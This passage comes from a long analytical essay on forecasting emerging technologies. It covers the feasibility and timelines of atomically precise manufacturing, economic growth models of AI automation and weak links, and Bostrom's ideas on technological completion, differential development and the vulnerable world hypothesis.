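Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought such machines were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that an arm would need about ten "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that so many wouldn't fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would stick to the fingers instead of coming off.

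*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need fingers to hold individual atoms. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley asked what would control the reaction instead. He argued that enzymes can do precise chemistry but need water, and that nothing that works in water can make a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern industry. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and may react wherever they collide. He said an arm would bring them together only at the intended place and angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.

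This didn't persuade Smalley. He argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong result, because an arm controls only a few directions of movement and the outcome of a reaction depends on the movements of many atoms at once. Drexler had said that in such cases engineers could choose other molecules or another product, but Smalley thought the list of combinations that work reliably would be "very, very short".

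Drexler's reply about fingers is convincing, because Smalley had criticised a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's point about the list is stronger, and only trying the reactions could settle it. A short list of workable reactions might still be enough to build useful things from diamond, but it would rule out a factory that could make almost anything. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who has worked on mechanosynthesis in the laboratory, expects it to work only with a limited range of materials.

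Congress asked for an independent review of the field, and the reviewers covered APM in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). They noted that a factory for large objects would need very high speed, near-perfect energy efficiency and a very low error rate. The error rate is a demanding requirement. If one placement in a million fails, an arm of 4 million atoms will contain four mistakes on average, and fewer than 2% of arms will be perfect. At one failure in a billion, 99.6% of arms will be perfect.

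Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) points out that the reviewers identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But they concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They called for experiments to test the theory, and Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* publicised that recommendation. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had "seen no evidence" that such machines were possible. But it discussed the subject only briefly and seems to have had Drexler's earlier assemblers in mind.

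### What laboratories can build

Researchers have two main routes towards APM. The "hard" route uses scanning probe microscopes, whose tips are sharp enough to move single atoms. IBM's 35 xenon atoms held their pattern only near absolute zero, because they had no strong bonds to the surface. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois found a way to make sturdier patterns. They covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen, removed chosen hydrogen atoms with the tip, and let other chemicals react with the exposed silicon. In 2004 Australian researchers used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, as a step towards a quantum computer.

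In that method, the tip determines where the structure is built, and ordinary chemical reactions build it. A Japanese group came closer to Drexler's idea in 2003, when it used mechanical force alone to pick up single silicon atoms and put them down again. Rintamaki calls the group's paper one of the most important in the history of APM, and lists five milestones for the field: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object big enough to see. By 2024, researchers had clearly reached only the first. A theoretical study in 2008 had proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but nobody had published an experiment that directly followed it up.

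The "soft" route starts with molecules that assemble themselves. In DNA origami, researchers design strands of DNA that fold into a chosen shape when mixed in a liquid. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) covers the uses of DNA origami in medicine and biological sensors. Researchers have also modified a rotating protein so that adding zinc stops it and removing the zinc starts it again.

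Drexler favours the soft route and expects soft machines to build stiffer ones in stages. The physicist Richard Jones also thinks it is the more promising of the two routes, but doubts that soft machines can lead to stiff ones. If Jones is right, progress in DNA origami is little help in predicting when Drexler's factory will be built.

### A chance of "ever"

One can forecast a technology that may be impossible by multiplying the chance that it is possible by the chance that it arrives by a given year if it is, much as with the LEAP panel's AGI forecast. Ben Snodin, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, made rough guesses at both for "advanced nanotechnology", which includes APM and anything else with similar abilities. He put the chance that it is possible between 20% and 70%, and gave a median arrival date of 2110 if it is. The other dates in the table's second column are invented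 to complete the example.

| By the end of | Chance if possible | Overall, if 20% likely to be possible | If 50% likely | If 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 2110 | 50% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| 2200 | 80% | 16% | 40% | 56% |
| Ever | 100% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

Someone who thinks the technology is probably impossible has no overall median date, because their cumulative probability of its arrival never reaches 50%. Even for someone who gives it a 70% chance of being possible, the overall median falls in about the 2170s, six decades after the 2110 that people are likely to quote.

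Failure to build the technology is also evidence that it is impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that it is possible, including a 25% chance that it arrives after 2110. If it has not arrived by 2110, the chance that it is possible falls to 25 / (25 + 50), or 33%. This applies only if people have tried as hard as the forecaster expected. Three decades with little funding are much weaker evidence.

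### Fifteen years away since 1992

Drexler's early statements were cautious. In 1991, he and two co-authors wrote in Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* that "No one knows" when the technology would arrive. When Eisenhart (1992) pressed him for a date in *Nanotechnology*, he estimated that a crude device for positioning molecules might take a few months, and that turning it into a tool that could build machines with a hundred moving parts might take five years. Making larger quantities would take several more years, and reaching advanced manufacturing perhaps another five. This "adds up to fifteen years", he said, "but I wouldn't place any great confidence on that number". He also told Senator Al Gore that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications.

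Others in the field gave similar dates. Ralph Merkle, who worked with Drexler on designs, expected real results in "maybe twenty years' time", according to *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, a 1993 magazine article. The same year, Drexler predicted that trends in miniaturisation would lead to molecule-sized computing devices around 2015, according to an archive at Elon University.

Those dates have passed, and nobody has used a positioning tool to build a machine with a hundred moving parts. Drexler had added up how long each step might take if it worked and someone paid for it, so his total allowed no time for steps that failed.

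Extrapolating from trends in chipmaking gave later dates. The National Research Council's reviewers calculated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, they would shrink from 90 nanometres to the atomic scale, 0.35 nanometres, in about 40 years, or around 2046. But the reviewers warned that silicon transistors stop working at that size, which would remove much of the reason to continue. Chipmakers also produce flat patterns, so even atomic-scale features wouldn't give them a machine that assembles molecules into solid objects.

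In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation, completed a roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology experts comment on Roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing* quotes Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex Labs, as saying the roadmap was the first to combine progress in all the key fields into research pathways towards APM. Rintamaki reports that it never received funding.

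Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists for its 2015 report. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that APM powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it later. Open Philanthropy found "little consensus" about whether APM is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. *Nanotechnology's spring*, a Works in Progress essay on the engineer J. Storrs Hall's case for the technology, again gives a timeline of "a decade or two", given enough urgency.

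The expected wait has therefore hardly changed since 1992. The 2015 forecast depended on investment that never came, so nobody can call it wrong, but it is also little help in predicting when APM will arrive without that investment.

Sceptics expect the technology to take much longer. Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something like it was 100 to 300 years away. Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040, without transformative AI coming first, at 1% to 2%. One reader put it below 1 in 10,000, arguing that no current research programme leads to the technology and that companies see no profit in starting one.

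### Can AI explain the market prices?

80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites a higher figure from Snodin, 4% to 5% by 2040. This one includes worlds in which transformative AI arrives first and speeds up the research:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (AI develops it in time) = 3%

Adding the 1% to 2% gives the total. Snodin calls all these numbers unstable.

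Probabilities are far higher on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. It has a market for each of three levels that Snodin defined: *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* (the "core" level), *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* and *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*.

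| Level | Snodin's definition | Snodin's chance that it is possible | Market price | Traders | Play money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Precise nanoscale machines mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, precise products | Certain, since ribosomes do it | 59% (March 2025) | 3 | 27 |
| Complex | The machines are very stiff, work fast in a vacuum and feed larger assembly systems | 50% | 41% (May 2026) | 13 | 259 |
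| Consequential | As complex, but products cost at most $1,000 per kilogram, and machinery makes its own weight in three days | 5% to 25% | 45% (April 2025) | 19 | 957 |

Since Snodin wrote, many forecasters have moved their dates for AGI to well before 2040. The next table shows the results of his formula with higher values and the same 50% chance that the technology is possible.

| Transformative AI by 2040 | AI develops the technology in time | Resulting chance by 2040 |
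|---|---|---|
| 16% | 40% | 3% |
| 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If only the date of AI changes, the chance rises to 16%, which closes about a third of the gap between Snodin's total and the 41% price for complex APM. Closing the rest would also require AI to develop the technology very quickly. That is possible, but AI would have to complete a great deal of slow laboratory work in a few years.

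AI can't close the gap for consequential APM, because faster research can't make an impossible technology possible. Snodin's 25% is therefore an upper limit, and a trader who accepts a price of 45% must disagree with Snodin about the physics.

The prices probably don't reflect any such reasoning. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units of play money, 37 times the total traded on the core question. Its markets open at 50% by default, and a few small bets may not have moved these very far. Manifold's *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* has 36 traders and is also near the middle, at 53%. People who disagree with the prices have little reason to correct them. Someone certain that consequential APM won't arrive could have bet against it in April 2025 and made 82% by 2040, only about 4% a year.

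The prices also don't fit together well. Anything that counts as consequential APM should count as complex APM too, so the consequential market's price should never be higher. It was 45%, against 41% for the complex market, but this may not be a contradiction, because the prices are a year apart and opinion may have changed. The consequential market's standard is much harder to meet, requiring 33 kilograms of product a day for every 100 kilograms of machinery, compared with one kilogram for the complex market.

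The core market's price seems correctly ranked, since the easiest level should have the highest probability. But the core market also has the strictest limit on misplaced atoms. It allows fewer than one in a million, while the complex market allows one in a thousand, so a system could count as complex without counting as core. The core rules also conflict with one of their examples, a protein with one wrong amino acid in 10,000, which would have far more than one misplaced atom per million.

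Snodin's figures are guesses too, but readers can see the steps and change any they disagree with. The market prices add almost no evidence.

### Expected effects

In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) asked whether APM would be good for society if it worked. They treated its total value as the sum of its effects in six areas, plus a term for anything they had missed, and judged whether each effect would be good or bad.

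| Area | Judgement | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Good, probably modest | Cheap goods and medicine, but more wealth matters less to people who are already well off |
| Environment | Good, perhaps the largest effect | Cleaner factories, cheap solar power, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military | Mixed | Could help nuclear disarmament, but also violent groups |
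| Surveillance | Unclear | Cheaper and more widespread monitoring |
| AI | Bad | More powerful computers could bring dangerous AI sooner |
| Space travel | Good | Easier travel and settlement |

They leaned towards thinking APM would be beneficial overall, mostly because of climate change, but didn't quantify the effects or draw a firm conclusion. The result also depends on the arrival date, which they left open. If APM arrives around 2110, people will already have prevented or suffered much of the climate damage it might have helped with, while the danger from weapons won't have shrunk in the same way.

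That danger comes mainly from factories that can build more factories. A one-kilogram factory that could copy itself in 10,000 seconds could become a tonne of factories in ten doublings, or about 28 hours. Open Philanthropy was mainly concerned about new kinds of drones and cheap centrifuges for enriching uranium, which a small group might be able to produce in secret. Countries might also race to build such weapons, or attack a rival that was about to get them.

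The best-known fear is "grey goo", in which tiny machines consume the Earth's resources to make copies of themselves. Drexler says this couldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to design the machines to do it. He and Phoenix consider it physically possible but think other dangers are more likely and would come first. To keep people from making weapons, Drexler suggests building factories that can make only a fixed range of products. This would protect against misuse by customers, but not by a government or group that could build its own factory.

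## Estimating the effect on economic growth

Even Drexler's factory might speed up economic growth less than AGI would. Hanson argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum) that radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper, which would affect less than 10% of US output. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace workers would matter far more.

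### Building workers like machines

A company can order more machines whenever it has the money, but the supply of workers grows only about as fast as the population. Economists often describe production with a formula like this one:

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23), because the same people have to run twice as many machines. If AI can do the work, a company can buy labour as well as capital. Doubling both doubles output, which then pays for twice as many new workers and machines as before. Output can therefore keep growing without new inventions or a larger human workforce.

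Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used this formula to work out how cheap AI workers would have to be for "explosive" growth, meaning a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak. With technology held constant, the condition is:

cost of building one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest. The human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²² operations a year, and a dollar's worth of AI hardware did about 2 × 10¹⁸, so hardware to match one brain would cost $15,000. At that price, explosive growth requires a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries.

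The weakest part of the estimate is the cost of AI workers, because estimates of the brain's computation are easily uncertain by a factor of ten. The formula implies that growth falls fivefold when AI workers become ten times more expensive. If AI needed ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same job, growth would be about 6% a year instead of 30%, even before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

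AI workers could also do research, and everyone can use a new idea at once. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would then accelerate even if doubling all the workers and machines raised output by only about 60%. Their calculation uses an estimate, based on US productivity data, of how much harder it is getting to find new ideas.

### Hanson's machine economy

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal model of such an economy when economists had written very little about the subject. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives the steady growth rate as:

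growth = (a + α × h + γ × p) / (1 − β − γ)

In this formula, a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), h is population growth (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (34.7%, which halves the price every two years). The other three numbers measure how much output depends on human labour (α = 0.25), ordinary capital (β = 0.5) and computers (γ = 0.02). While people do the work:

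(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

When machines can do every job, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator grows because workers now get cheaper as fast as computers do, and the denominator shrinks because the economy can produce more of its own inputs. If people keep some jobs, so that α falls only to 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

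Hanson calls these values conservative, and in one respect they are, because faster growth doesn't speed up invention in this version of the model. But the model also assumes that new machines are ready instantly and never wear out, and that computers keep halving in price. A variation in which technology improves with experience is too sensitive to α to trust. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate.

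The predictions for wages are more robust. As long as computers do few jobs, wages rise, because a person's work is worth more when machines do the surrounding jobs well. Once it is profitable to build machines that can do any job, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. At Hanson's rate, a salary of $64,000 would drop to $2,000 in ten years, while world output grew about 90-fold. Wages could keep rising only in jobs that customers insist on having people do, such as waiting tables for the rich.

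Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that computation is easier to expand than the other things workers need. The world's supply of computation doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge project. If AI workers multiply faster than the things they work with, each additional worker adds less to output, and wages fall.

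Hanson later applied the argument to whole brain emulations, or "ems". *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes an economy in which factories make ems as fast as they make the machines that ems operate, so output might double in a month, a week or even less. In this economy, ems' wages fall to the cost of keeping an em running. Most ems live in a few enormous cities, because they can meet without travelling and so avoid traffic jams. Humans mostly retire and live on their investments.

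An economy would need much more than cheap labour to double its output every month. If its capital is worth three years of output, output would take about two years to double even if people invested everything they produced. For output to double every month, the capital would have to produce its own value every six weeks. Abundant workers would get more out of each machine, but nobody has shown that they could get that much more. Hanson's figure relies heavily on the historical growth modes, which are weak evidence.

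The comfortable retirement is doubtful too. Humans as a group could retire comfortably if they kept a constant share of the capital, but someone who owns nothing except the ability to work would have almost no income. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* points out that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. A review on Econlib (2016) quotes this passage as an example of reassurance that backfires.

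### When AI can do only half the work

Growth looks very different if people remain essential to part of the work. Suppose that AI does half of the tasks in an economy, people do the other half, and neither half is much use without the other:

Y = 1 / (0.5/H + 0.5/M)

Y is output, H is human input and M is machine input. The table keeps H at 1 and increases M.

| Machine input (M) | Output (Y) | Growth in output if M then rises by 30% |
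|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 8% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | None |

Output at most doubles, however large M becomes. A hospital with instant, free paperwork still needs nurses at the bedside. Economists call tasks that limit total output "weak links", and sometimes cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a stiff rubber seal failed.

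The limit is 2 if people who lose their tasks to machines don't help with the remaining ones. If they all switch to those tasks, H doubles and so does the limit. The next table extends the formula to other shares of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Highest possible output, if displaced workers stop working | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
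| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

In the last row, every task is automated and the formula becomes Y = M, so 30% more machine input always gives 30% more output, which can pay for the next 30% increase in input. This is the same as the economy of copyable workers described earlier. It requires automating every task, although the one-off gains before then can be enormous.

In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), long-run growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, output still rises a good deal, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth may or may not explode. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests one way the last tasks could be automated. Data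 from production lets machines take over more tasks, and more machines produce more data. Either process alone gives finite growth, but together they can lead to an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes such physical work, so a system could meet the definition and still leave the economy with many weak links until someone built good enough robots.

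### How weak are the links?

The numbers also depend on how well one task can make up for another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5 in the example above. When AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share S of the economy, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − S))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Free and unlimited software would therefore raise output by 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They estimate that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple output if σ is 0.75. Nobody has observed an economy in which a third of the work is free, so any value of σ for that case is an extrapolation.

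History offers some evidence that weak links strongly limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an essay by Charles Jones, who notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that rate. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but users' productivity has not risen in proportion.

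This is good evidence about technologies that help people work, but weaker evidence about one that could replace them at everything. Jones doesn't rule out explosive growth, but he argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

To estimate the delay before growth accelerates, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which automation also speeds up invention. If machines improve at the pace seen across American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

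Both versions rely on a shaky measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". From its answers, they calculated that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. When they halved the rate of automation that ChatGPT had estimated, this minimum fell to 0.1 points. The argument about weak links still holds, but the projected dates could change a lot.

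Some critics think the dates are far too late. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), cites 13% growth by 2040 as the paper's fastest result, but expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by then. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

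### From 0.1% to 30%

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% (Shenk, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). The lowest come from economists who multiply the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply by the savings on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on 5% of the economy's tasks over ten years, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1% a year. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is about this size. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

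| Forecaster | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI cheaply takes over few tasks within ten years | Adds under 0.1 points a year to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Similar approach, with more optimistic data | Adds 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower version | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster version | Machines improve as in the computer industry | Growth near 10% a year by 2040 |
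| Davidson | Sufficiently advanced AI exists and can replace labour | 30% chance of explosive growth this century |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Includes the chance that AI never automates most work | About even odds of explosive growth this century |

Acemoglu's result can't settle whether AGI would cause explosive growth, because it covers a decade in which AI does only a little of the work. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gives a 30% chance of explosive growth if very capable AI already exists. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves give higher odds, even though they also allow for the possibility that such AI never arrives.

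Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to the claim that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and customers who prefer goods made by people. They thought many of the objections failed because nobody had quantified them. They took regulation seriously, though they thought it would need lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to cheat. Jones and Tonetti have since quantified the objection about bottlenecks, so it is stronger than it was in 2023.

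Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tries to combine the two kinds of forecast in one model. Investment buys effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation then raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in AI. Users can change the bottlenecks, the cost of expanding quickly, and whether displaced workers find other tasks. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth.

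GATE probably makes investment too easy, though. In its basic version, a single planner knows what future AI will be able to do and invests to maximise everyone's consumption. Real investors don't know whether a data centre will pay off, and a company doesn't count benefits that go to its competitors. Optional settings account for both problems. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and all technological progress unrelated to AI.

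### Measured effects in late 2026

So far, AI has raised US output mainly through spending on data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts this spending at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the extra went on imports, which don't add to US output. The remaining quarter was 0.3% of GDP. In Furman's simulation, which uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, the buildout's total effect is also 0.3%. Including the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%.

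These figures measure demand and exclude any gains in worker productivity from AI. They would be much the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman sees signs of productivity gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

US output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007, but has grown by an average of only 1.6% a year since then, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025). In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that most of the recent rise in productivity growth came before generative AI spread. They also find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs are small and mixed.

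Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies entered a "harvest phase". The phrase refers to the "J-curve", the idea that companies must retrain staff and reorganise work before they benefit from a major technology. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains that statistics initially miss much of this investment, so measured gains come late. The J-curve is plausible, but its supporters can use it to excuse any disappointing figure unless they say when the gains should appear.

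The data are evidence against the view that today's AI would transform the economy within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes US growth of 2.4% in 2025, which also fits poorly with Jones and Tonetti's faster version, in which growth starts at 4.2% a year. We can't yet tell from the data whether Acemoglu's estimate or Aghion and Bunel's is more accurate, because productivity growth often changes by more than 0.7 percentage points from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

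AI's early effects on output are almost no evidence about whether growth will later become explosive. If the half-and-half formula is adapted to an economy in which AI does 5% of the tasks, even perfect AI would raise output by only about 5% in total, whether the other 95% will be automated in ten years or never. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, an economy that ends in explosive growth and one that ends in stagnation follow indistinguishable paths for 75 years.

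### What economists and forecasters expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median answer in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

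The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. If it happened, experts expected annual growth of around 4% by 2050, according to the paper's abstract, or 3.5%, according to a thread by the researchers quoted by Marginal Revolution. Either rate would be high for a rich country, but even at 4% the economy would take 18 years to double, compared with 18 months for Hanson's machine economy.

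Other changes in the rapid scenario are larger. The share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI causes about half of that drop, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of Americans hold 80% of the wealth, the highest share since 1939.

Differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts. Most of the rest came from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would therefore do little to settle disagreement about growth. Economists would need better evidence on weak links, such as whether companies that automate most of a job manage to automate the rest of it.

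The Forecasting Research Institute reports the LEAP panel's forecasts on Silver's ten-point scale, which cover more than the economy. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

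The most likely level of impact, similar to electricity's, fits the economists' forecasts, since the US economy kept growing at its trend rate of 2% as it adopted electricity. The next level, similar to farming's, is harder to reconcile with those forecasts. Farming made growth hundreds of times faster than it had been under hunting, and experts gave a 35% chance to an impact at least that large. But panelists may have been thinking of changes that GDP doesn't measure. For example, 73% of the experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 68% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

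## Why the order of arrival might matter

The forecasts so far treat the technologies one at a time, but the effects of each may depend on which of the others already exist. If people could emulate human brains before anyone built AGI, for example, the emulations might help to build it safely. Emulations that arrived ten years after AGI would be too late for that. Macrostrategists ask which order would be best and whether anyone can bring it about. Their reasoning usually follows these steps:

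1. If research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide.
2. Research will continue.
3. So efforts to stop a technology mostly change when it arrives, not whether it does.
4. How much good or harm a technology does depends on what else exists when it arrives.
5. Some people can change the order of arrival, and can tell which order is better.
6. They should therefore try to bring about the better order.

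### Will people invent everything possible?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called the first step the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. It concerns capabilities, such as being able to fly, rather than particular machines. It implies that if governments refused to fund research into one capability, people would still gain it later. They might find an indirect route, or general progress might make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough.

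Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody ever reaches it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though they continue other research. The conjecture also applies only to capabilities that are physically possible, so it gives no reason to expect APM unless Drexler's physics is right.

The conjecture gives no dates either. People flew small paper lanterns on hot air before 200 AD, but nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. A first flight in 300 or 3000 would fit the conjecture equally well. It is almost impossible to test, because any capability people still lack might arrive later.

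If the conjecture is right, a ban only delays a technology unless it lasts as long as research does. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready for it. But advanced technology might save people alive today from dying of old age, so someone who cares mainly about them has more reason to hurry. Bostrom has since modelled this trade-off.

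### Defences before weapons

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that we should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Suppose that a new weapon arrives in 2040 and a defence against it in 2060, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% in each year between the two. The total chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If governments delay the weapon until 2045 and bring the defence forward to 2050, the gap shrinks to five years and the total chance falls to 10%. Both technologies still arrive, so the principle is compatible with the completion conjecture.

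*Preparing for Launch*, by the think tank IFP, applies the principle to AI policy and argues that too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers. AI might also shorten the gaps between inventions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of new technology arrives within a decade, which would shorten a 20-year gap to two years. There would be less time for a catastrophe to happen during the gap, but governments would also have less time to agree on a treaty.

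Protection against a dangerous technology may not always arrive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it could not be uninvented. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball, but they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If they had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, anyone could have destroyed a city, and a few people would have done so.

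The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes
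- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together
- people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

If the hypothesis and the completion conjecture are both true, someone will eventually draw a black ball, and changing the order may only buy time. In the weapon example, a 2% yearly risk with no defence compounds to 87% over a century. Bostrom accepts that differential development can't solve this problem. The general solution he describes combines extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and strong global governance. These could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, and he says almost nothing about their downsides.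 He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Differential development also requires people to predict whether a technology will be beneficial or harmful before they develop it. Sometimes this is easy. Bostrom advises against research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy wouldn't make up for making bombs easier to build. He recommends speeding up technology for monitoring disease outbreaks. The effects of whole brain emulation are much harder to predict.

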